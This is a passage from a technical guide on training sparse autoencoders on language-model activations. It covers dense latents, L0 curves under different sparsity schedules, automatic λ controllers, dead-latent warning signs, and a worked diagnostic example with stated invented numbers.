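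This is strong evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the language model uses those directions. The control removed the same number of latents but probably much less variance, so dense latents could form along these directions simply because the variance there is large. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing dense latents with the directions of greatest variance. One pair of latents largely reproduced the first of these directions, but the others didn't lie mostly within the top five.

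### What dense latents represent

Dense latents probably form opposite pairs because latent values can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go above or below a middle value. Sun and colleagues score each latent by finding the latent most opposite to it and multiplying the pair's encoder similarity by their decoder similarity. Similarities of −0.97 and −0.96, for example, give a score of 0.93. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. One or the other latent in such a pair can be on for most tokens, which makes both dense even though they describe a single quantity.

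Besides the latents that track position, word type and initial letters, Sun and colleagues found a group that helps control how confident the language model is. The model's last step multiplies the activation vector by a matrix to score each possible next token, and some directions hardly affect those scores. At layer 25, latents aligned with such directions made up 40% of the dense latents. Removing some of them noticeably changed how widely the model spread its predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers held the model's normalisation step fixed, which suggests the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step.

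Another group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from text to text. In one document, a pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from its search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues added the directions of such latents to the model's activations and used another language model to judge whether the generated text matched the latent's examples. For the pairs that worked best, the judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53–80% when they came from other documents. These latents may mark whichever topic is active, or they may represent something abstract that nobody has identified.

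Fewer than half of the dense latents have an explanation so far. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. Others may span the right space with the wrong directions, since latents that fire together so often can span the same space with many equivalent sets of directions. Their detailed analysis covers only one width and one level of sparsity per layer, so it doesn't show that the very dense latents that appear when L0 is far too high are meaningful.

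Deleting or penalising every latent above the 10% threshold is therefore a mistake. A dense latent that has an opposite partner, or that tracks position in the text, probably reflects something real in the activations. The case for treating a dense latent as a fault is stronger when it fires without any pattern and removing it barely changes the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

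## Reading the L0 curve during a training run

Most training programs log L0 every few hundred steps, so a fault can show up on the curve long before the final evaluation. The normal shape of the curve depends on the method, because each method starts from a different L0 and tightens its sparsity constraint at a different speed. Papers usually report only the final L0, so the curve shapes described here come mostly from published schedules and practitioners' experience.

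Any L0 curve contains some noise. If the per-token standard deviation is 20, the average over a batch of 2,048 shuffled tokens typically varies by about 0.4 between batches. A move from 100 to 101 in one batch can therefore be ignored, but a lasting move from 100 to 105 is a real change. A logarithmic axis makes the curve easier to read, since L0 can start above 10,000 and end below 100.

### Healthy curves for each method

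This table assumes a dictionary of 32,768 latents:

| Method | L0 at the start | Healthy curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, short λ warm-up | about 16,000 | falls quickly, then levels off | inferred from the schedule |
| JumpReLU, Anthropic's recipe | about 10,000 | falls throughout the run | published start, inferred fall |
| The same, λ warm-up over 100 million tokens | about 10,000 | falls early, then levels off | inferred from the schedule |
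| JumpReLU, older DeepMind recipe | about 16,000 | falls little until about a billion tokens | practitioners' reports |
| TopK and BatchTopK | k | flat | by construction |

An L1 autoencoder starts with about half its latents active because its encoder rows are random directions and its biases are zero, so a pre-activation is as likely to be positive as negative. As the L1 coefficient λ rises during the warm-up, the penalty switches off latents that contribute little. L0 levels off soon after the warm-up ends, once the remaining latents reduce the error by enough to offset the penalty they add. It may keep drifting slowly because the dictionary is still improving. A longer warm-up makes L0 fall more slowly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise λ over the first third of the run, so L0 shouldn't settle before that third ends.

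Anthropic raises λ over the whole run, so L0 should keep falling until the end. Anthropic's 2024 L1 results for the MLP of a four-layer model give a rough idea of the curve's shape. If L0 adjusted immediately as λ rose to 10, it would be 264 a fifth of the way through the run, 70 halfway through and 26.5 at the end.

By the same estimate, L0 would still have to fall from about 36 to 26.5 in the last fifth of the run. Anthropic lowers the learning rate to zero over that same period, so the weights may adjust too slowly, and the final L0 may be higher than the same λ would eventually give. The L0 of such a run stopped halfway is also misleading, because λ is then only half its intended value. But a single run can serve as a rough sweep over λ, since its L0 at the halfway point suggests what a full run with half the final λ might reach.

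*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) follows most of Anthropic's recipe but raises λ only over the first 100 million tokens, so λ is constant for the last 90% of its billion-token runs. It also leaves out the learning-rate decay. Any change in L0 after λ stops rising therefore comes from the autoencoder and not from the schedule, which makes the curve easier to read.

Under the older DeepMind recipe, a flat curve is hard to interpret because practitioners see L0 move little before about a billion tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens and checked from the training curves that every autoencoder had converged by then. This puts an upper limit on when L0 settled but doesn't show the exact point.

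A billion tokens isn't always necessary. Karvonen and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders on 500 million tokens with a version of the older procedure, and their comparison includes L0 values below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the older procedure on 200 million synthetic vectors and reached L0 values from 15 to 45. They set both the starting threshold and the window width to 1.0, for vectors with an average length of 28. Relative to vector length, both settings are about 36 times as large as in the DeepMind recipe. The thresholds therefore don't have to rise as far, and more tokens fall inside the window, which may be why L0 responded sooner in these runs.

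With TopK, L0 equals k from the first step, so training progress has to be judged from the reconstruction error and the share of dead latents instead. For BatchTopK, it also helps to log the smallest activation kept in each batch. If this cut-off is still drifting near the end of training, a threshold averaged over earlier batches will be out of date. Running the autoencoder with its current threshold on a fixed held-out batch every few thousand steps gives an L0 curve that can change during training.

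A level L0 curve is not a reason to stop training. Karvonen and colleagues tested their TopK and ReLU autoencoders after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens, then kept improving slowly. They caution that small numerical gains can reflect large qualitative ones, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for wide dictionaries.

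### Penalty schedules on one timeline

Take a run of 500 million tokens, as in *SAEBench*, with batches of 2,048 vectors. It has about 244,000 steps. Suppose the sparsity penalty warms up over the first 5,000 steps and the learning rate decays over the last 20% of the run. The table shows when these changes would happen, along with the equivalent points in other schedules:

| Event | Step | Share of the run |
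|---|---|---|
| First 10-million-token window for counting dead latents ends | 4,900 | 2% |
| Penalty reaches full strength after a 5,000-step warm-up | 5,000 | 2% |
| λ reaches full strength in the older JumpReLU recipe | 10,000 | 4% |
| Many test scores have made most of their progress | 24,400 | 10% |
| λ reaches full strength after a 100-million-token warm-up | 48,800 | 20% |
| λ reaches full strength after a warm-up over a third of the run | 81,400 | 33% |
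| Learning rate begins to decay | 195,000 | 80% |
| λ reaches full strength in Anthropic's recipe | 244,000 | 100% |
| L0 starts to fall in the older JumpReLU recipe, according to practitioners | 488,000 | after the run has ended |

Whether an L0 curve is healthy therefore depends on the schedule. If L0 is still falling steeply at step 60,000, an L1 run with the short warm-up probably has a problem, but this is expected under Anthropic's recipe. If practitioners' experience with the older recipe applied here, the run would end before L0 had moved much.

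The number of tokens covered by a schedule given in steps also depends on the batch size. The older recipe's 10,000-step warm-up covers 20 million tokens here, but 41 million at its original batch size of 4,096. It's safer to convert every schedule to tokens before copying it.

When the learning rate starts to decay, the reconstruction error often drops slightly, because smaller steps leave less jitter in the weights. L0 may shift at the same time. A small, smooth change in L0 during the decay, such as at step 195,000, is therefore not a warning sign, although the same change before the decay, at step 120,000, would need an explanation.

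### Approaching the target from above or below

L1 and JumpReLU runs normally start with thousands of active latents and so reach their final L0 from above, which may be an advantage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both directions by training two BatchTopK autoencoders on their synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. One autoencoder started with an L0 of 20 and the other with an L0 of 2. In both, L0 changed linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then stayed there for another 5,000.

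The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, even though its final L0 was exactly right.

This is probably because a low L0 pushes latents to mix features, and these latents may then stay stuck in a local minimum when L0 rises. A high L0 doesn't favor any particular wrong dictionary, so training can still reach the correct one as L0 falls.

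The "cat" and "dog" example of feature absorption shows how latents can stay merged. With one active latent per token, the merged dictionary reconstructs both kinds of token perfectly. Raising the limit to the true L0 of 1.5 doesn't separate "animal" from "dog", because the reconstruction error is already zero and provides no gradient.

This example is an extreme case. The general theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* supports only the first half of the explanation, that a low L0 pushes training away from the correct directions. It doesn't prove that the mixtures remain once L0 is right.

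The experiment's starting points were also rather lopsided, with the high one at 1.8 times the true L0 and the low one at less than a fifth of it. A start at 6 would have been a fairer match for 20 and might have done less damage. The autoencoders spent only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so a longer final phase might have repaired more latents. The features were also orthogonal and fired far more often than most features in a language model.

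The result is a good reason to avoid long periods at a very low L0, and to be suspicious of an autoencoder made denser by continuing training from a very sparse one. It doesn't show that a brief dip from 100 to 90 ruins a real run. Starting at a high L0 has little downside by comparison, apart from some extra computation if the code takes advantage of sparsity.

### Lowering k during training

In a TopK autoencoder, approaching the target L0 from above means lowering k during training. Latents that were useful at a high k may stop firing as k falls. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) lowered k from 500 to 50 in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* and found that many latents died.

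They worked with images instead of text. Their main network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents to an internal layer with 4,096 entries, and trained the two networks together while k fell. One dataset, dSprites, contains simple black-and-white shapes that vary in five ways. The other, Shapes3D, contains coloured scenes that vary in six.

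| Dataset | Dead latents at k = 500 | Dead latents at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Shapes3D | 4.8% | 62.7% |

Training for another 100 epochs (passes through the training data) at the final sparsity revived no latents on dSprites and only about 3% on Shapes3D. When Roy and colleagues replaced TopK with an L1 penalty and raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1, even more latents died, 41.7% on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D.

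They conclude that this collapse is intrinsic to sparsification, but the evidence is weak. The comparison between k = 500 and k = 50 can't separate the effect of lowering k from the effect of a low k. A network trained at k = 50 from the start might have had just as many dead latents. The images also vary in only five or six ways, so representing them may not require 8,192 latents.

The method for reviving latents reinitialised inactive ones only when more than half of all latents were dead, so it may never have run on dSprites, where the share of dead latents ended at 34%. The paper also gives two counts of specialised latents on dSprites at k = 50, 1,188 in one table and 328 in another, so its finer comparisons need caution.

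The schedule may have made matters worse. It holds k at 500 for five epochs, then follows a quarter of a cosine curve until epoch 45:

k = 50 + 450 × cos(πτ/2)

where τ rises from 0 to 1. Halfway through, k is still 368. At τ = 0.9 it is 120, so k falls by more than half in the last four epochs of the schedule. The autoencoder then has only five epochs left at k = 50. If you lower k in your own runs, a schedule that reduces it by a fixed percentage at each step would spread the change more evenly. It's also sensible to leave a long final phase at the target and to train a control with a constant k.

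### Adjusting λ automatically

To reach a chosen L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that multiplies the original λ by a factor m, which starts at 1.

At each step, the controller first updates two running averages. The first, s, is a smoothed L0, and the second, r, is its rate of change:

s = 0.99 × previous s + 0.01 × L0 of the batch

r = 0.95 × previous r + 0.05 × (s − previous s)

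For a target of T active latents, it then calculates the size of the adjustment:

Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |s − T| / T)

The factor g is normally 1, but it is 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target. If s is above the target, the controller multiplies m by 1 + Δ, which strengthens the penalty. If s is below, it multiplies m by 1 − Δ. It also keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

Here is how quickly m changes when the target is 25:

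| Smoothed L0 | Direction of L0 | Change in m per step | Steps to double m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | steady or rising | +0.03% | 2,300 |
| 25.5 | rising | +0.006% | 11,700 |
| 40 | falling | +0.0003% | 231,000 |

In the last row, doubling m would take longer than the entire run of about 195,000 steps. The controller therefore practically stops changing λ while L0 is falling by itself. This reduces the risk of overshooting, since an earlier change in λ may not have taken full effect yet.

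Engineers call this an integral controller because m accumulates the adjustments from all earlier steps. It keeps changing m as long as L0 differs from the target, so it has no built-in offset from the target. But with a squared penalty on the distance between L0 and the target, L0 normally settles slightly above the target.

In the L1 runs, λ warms up over the first third of training, and then the controller brings L0 to its target. In the JumpReLU runs, the controller works from the start, without a warm-up. Logging m is useful in both cases. If m reaches 100 and L0 is still too high, the original λ was far too small or the thresholds aren't responding. The controller can keep changing m after the learning rate has become too small for the weights to respond, so the final m may not be the value that produced the final L0.

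A simpler controller changes λ by a fixed percentage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use one for an autoencoder that encodes whole steps of a language model's reasoning instead of single tokens. After each window of training, they compare the average sparsity penalty with a target:

- If it is above the target, multiply λ by 1.01.
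- If it is below the target, multiply λ by 0.99.

They also keep λ within fixed limits. A tenfold increase in λ takes 231 updates. Since the adjustment never gets smaller, λ keeps moving up and down by at least 1% around the value that holds L0 at the target. This is harmless if L0 responds quickly, but if L0 takes longer than the window to respond, λ can go well past the right value before it turns back.

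Yang and colleagues set a target for L1 rather than L0, so the target doesn't fix the number of active latents. They also add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each latent value, which stops the network from relying on extremely small values to lower the penalty. To control the number of active latents, you would have to replace the average L1 in their rule with the average L0.

### Searching for the best L0 during a run

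A controller needs a target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the target automatically, by looking for the L0 that minimises c_dec, the measure of overlap between decoder directions. The search repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Change L0 by a small amount.
2. Train for 100 steps.
3. Average c_dec over the last 10 steps.
4. Divide the change in c_dec by the change in L0 to estimate the slope.
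5. Give the slope to the Adam optimiser, which chooses the next change in L0.

This worked very well on synthetic data, but on real language models it needed a lot of tuning. The starting L0, the optimiser's learning rate and the limits on each change all strongly affected the result.

c_dec is nearly flat above the best L0, so the slope there is small and noisy. c_dec also takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, so a measurement 100 steps later may mostly reflect earlier changes. As a result, the search can go past the best L0 or swing back and forth around it. Going too low is the more serious mistake because the latents may not recover, so the search has to start high and come down slowly.

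To keep L0 moving down across the flat region, the researchers adjust the estimated slope, g, before giving it to the optimiser:

adjusted slope = g − 0.1 × |g|

The printed formula appears to nudge L0 upwards, although the intent is to nudge it downwards. An optimiser that minimises c_dec lowers L0 when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. The adjustment shrinks a positive slope from 1 to 0.9 and strengthens a negative one from −1 to −1.1. Adding 0.1 × |g| instead of subtracting it would have the intended effect. The code may use a different sign convention, so anyone reimplementing the method should check this.

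Until someone makes the search reliable, a small sweep of separate runs is a better way to choose L0 for a language model. The sweep takes more compute, but each autoencoder has time to settle before you measure c_dec, and a run with too low an L0 doesn't harm the others.

### Warning signs

The table lists five common problems. The last column separates published results from practitioners' reports and from inferences based on how the methods work.

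| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 collapses towards zero | λ is too strong for the scale of the loss or inputs, or rises too quickly | FVU is close to 1 and dead latents increase sharply | correct the scaling, lower λ or lengthen the warm-up, then restart | inferred; published synthetic evidence for restarting |
| L0 stays high | λ is too weak or still rising, or the JumpReLU thresholds get too little gradient | log λ and the share of pre-activations inside the window | wait for the warm-up, raise λ, widen the window or change recipe | practitioners' reports and inference |
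| L0 oscillates | a controller changes λ faster than L0 can respond | hold λ fixed for several thousand steps and see whether the swings stop | make smaller or less frequent adjustments | inferred; published reports of oscillation in the c_dec search |
| L0 is on target but dead latents increase | fewer latents are supplying the same count | plot the mean firing frequency of live latents and find when the deaths began | revive dead latents, or restart with a slower schedule if L0 dipped first | published dead-latent results; inferred link to a dip |
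| L0 differs between training and inference | a badly estimated threshold, different text or special tokens | apply the training rule and the threshold to the same held-out batch | re-estimate the threshold over many batches, or correct the token filter | published examples |

If L0 collapses, lowering λ in the same run may bring L0 back to its target without repairing the dictionary. Some latents may be dead, and others may have learned mixtures of features while L0 was very low. If the collapse happened early, restarting wastes little compute.

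A high L0 takes longer to diagnose. One useful test is to start two short runs with λ values a factor of ten apart. If their L0 curves separate after the warm-up, λ is working but needs a different value. If the curves stay together, an L1 run probably has a bug or a penalty too small to matter. With the older JumpReLU recipe, the thresholds may simply not have moved far enough yet. Counting the pre-activations inside the window is more informative for that recipe, because the thresholds can hardly learn when the window is almost empty.

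A rising number of dead latents is the easiest problem to miss, because L0 still looks perfect. The per-latent firing frequencies already needed for a histogram are enough to detect it. This check is essential for TopK, because L0 can stay exactly at k even when most latents are dead.

Running the same batch through both selection rules helps explain a gap between training and inference L0. If the two L0 values differ, the threshold is wrong, as it was in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders. If they agree, the gap probably comes from a difference between the training text and the new text, or from how the code handles special tokens.

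### Diagnosing one run

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a JumpReLU autoencoder with 32,768 latents for 244,000 steps, with a target L0 of 100. Every 100 steps, a controller multiplies λ by 1.01 if L0 is above 100 and by 0.99 if it is below. The training program counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, or about 4,900 steps.

| Step | λ relative to its start | L0 | FVU | Dead latents |
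|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 900 | 0.14 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 7.3 | 240 | 0.21 | 3% |
| 26,000 | 13.3 | 100 | 0.29 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 8.9 | 58 | 0.36 | 14% |
| 36,000 | 4.9 | 98 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 101 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 244,000 | 5.0 | 100 | 0.30 | 31% |

Judging by the last row alone, the controller worked and the autoencoder has a separate problem with dead latents. About 10,200 latents are dead, and the live ones fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, rather than the 0.31% expected if every latent were live. The natural response would be to add a loss that revives dead latents.

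The earlier rows suggest a different cause. At about step 16,200, λ reached 5 times its starting value, the level that later held L0 at 100. But L0 had not yet fully responded to earlier changes in λ, so the controller kept raising λ for nearly 10,000 more steps. When L0 crossed the target, λ was more than 2.5 times the level needed, and L0 fell to 58 before recovering. Most of the deaths appear in the log between steps 26,000 and 36,000. Because the count lags by up to 4,900 steps, this timing is consistent with latents having stopped activating as L0 approached and passed its target.

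To check whether the controller caused the latents to die, the researcher resumes training from the checkpoint at step 15,000, when λ was 4.4 times its starting value. She raises λ to 5 and holds it fixed. If about 30% of the latents still die, the controller wasn't the cause, and the starting weights or the penalty itself are more likely.

Suppose the second run instead comes down to an L0 of 104 without dipping, and ends with 4% dead latents and an FVU of 0.27. The controller's overshoot then explains most of the deaths. The researcher can keep the second autoencoder, since 104 is close enough to 100 for most uses. For future runs, she could use the *SynthSAEBench* rule, which almost stops changing λ while L0 is moving towards its target.

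The lower error doesn't prove that the second dictionary has cleaner latents, because it has about 8,800 more live latents and a slightly higher L0. To find out whether the dip also caused lasting mixing, she would have to compare the two autoencoders on sparse probing or another test that doesn't depend on reconstruction. Comparing c_dec would be less conclusive because the numbers of live latents differ so much.
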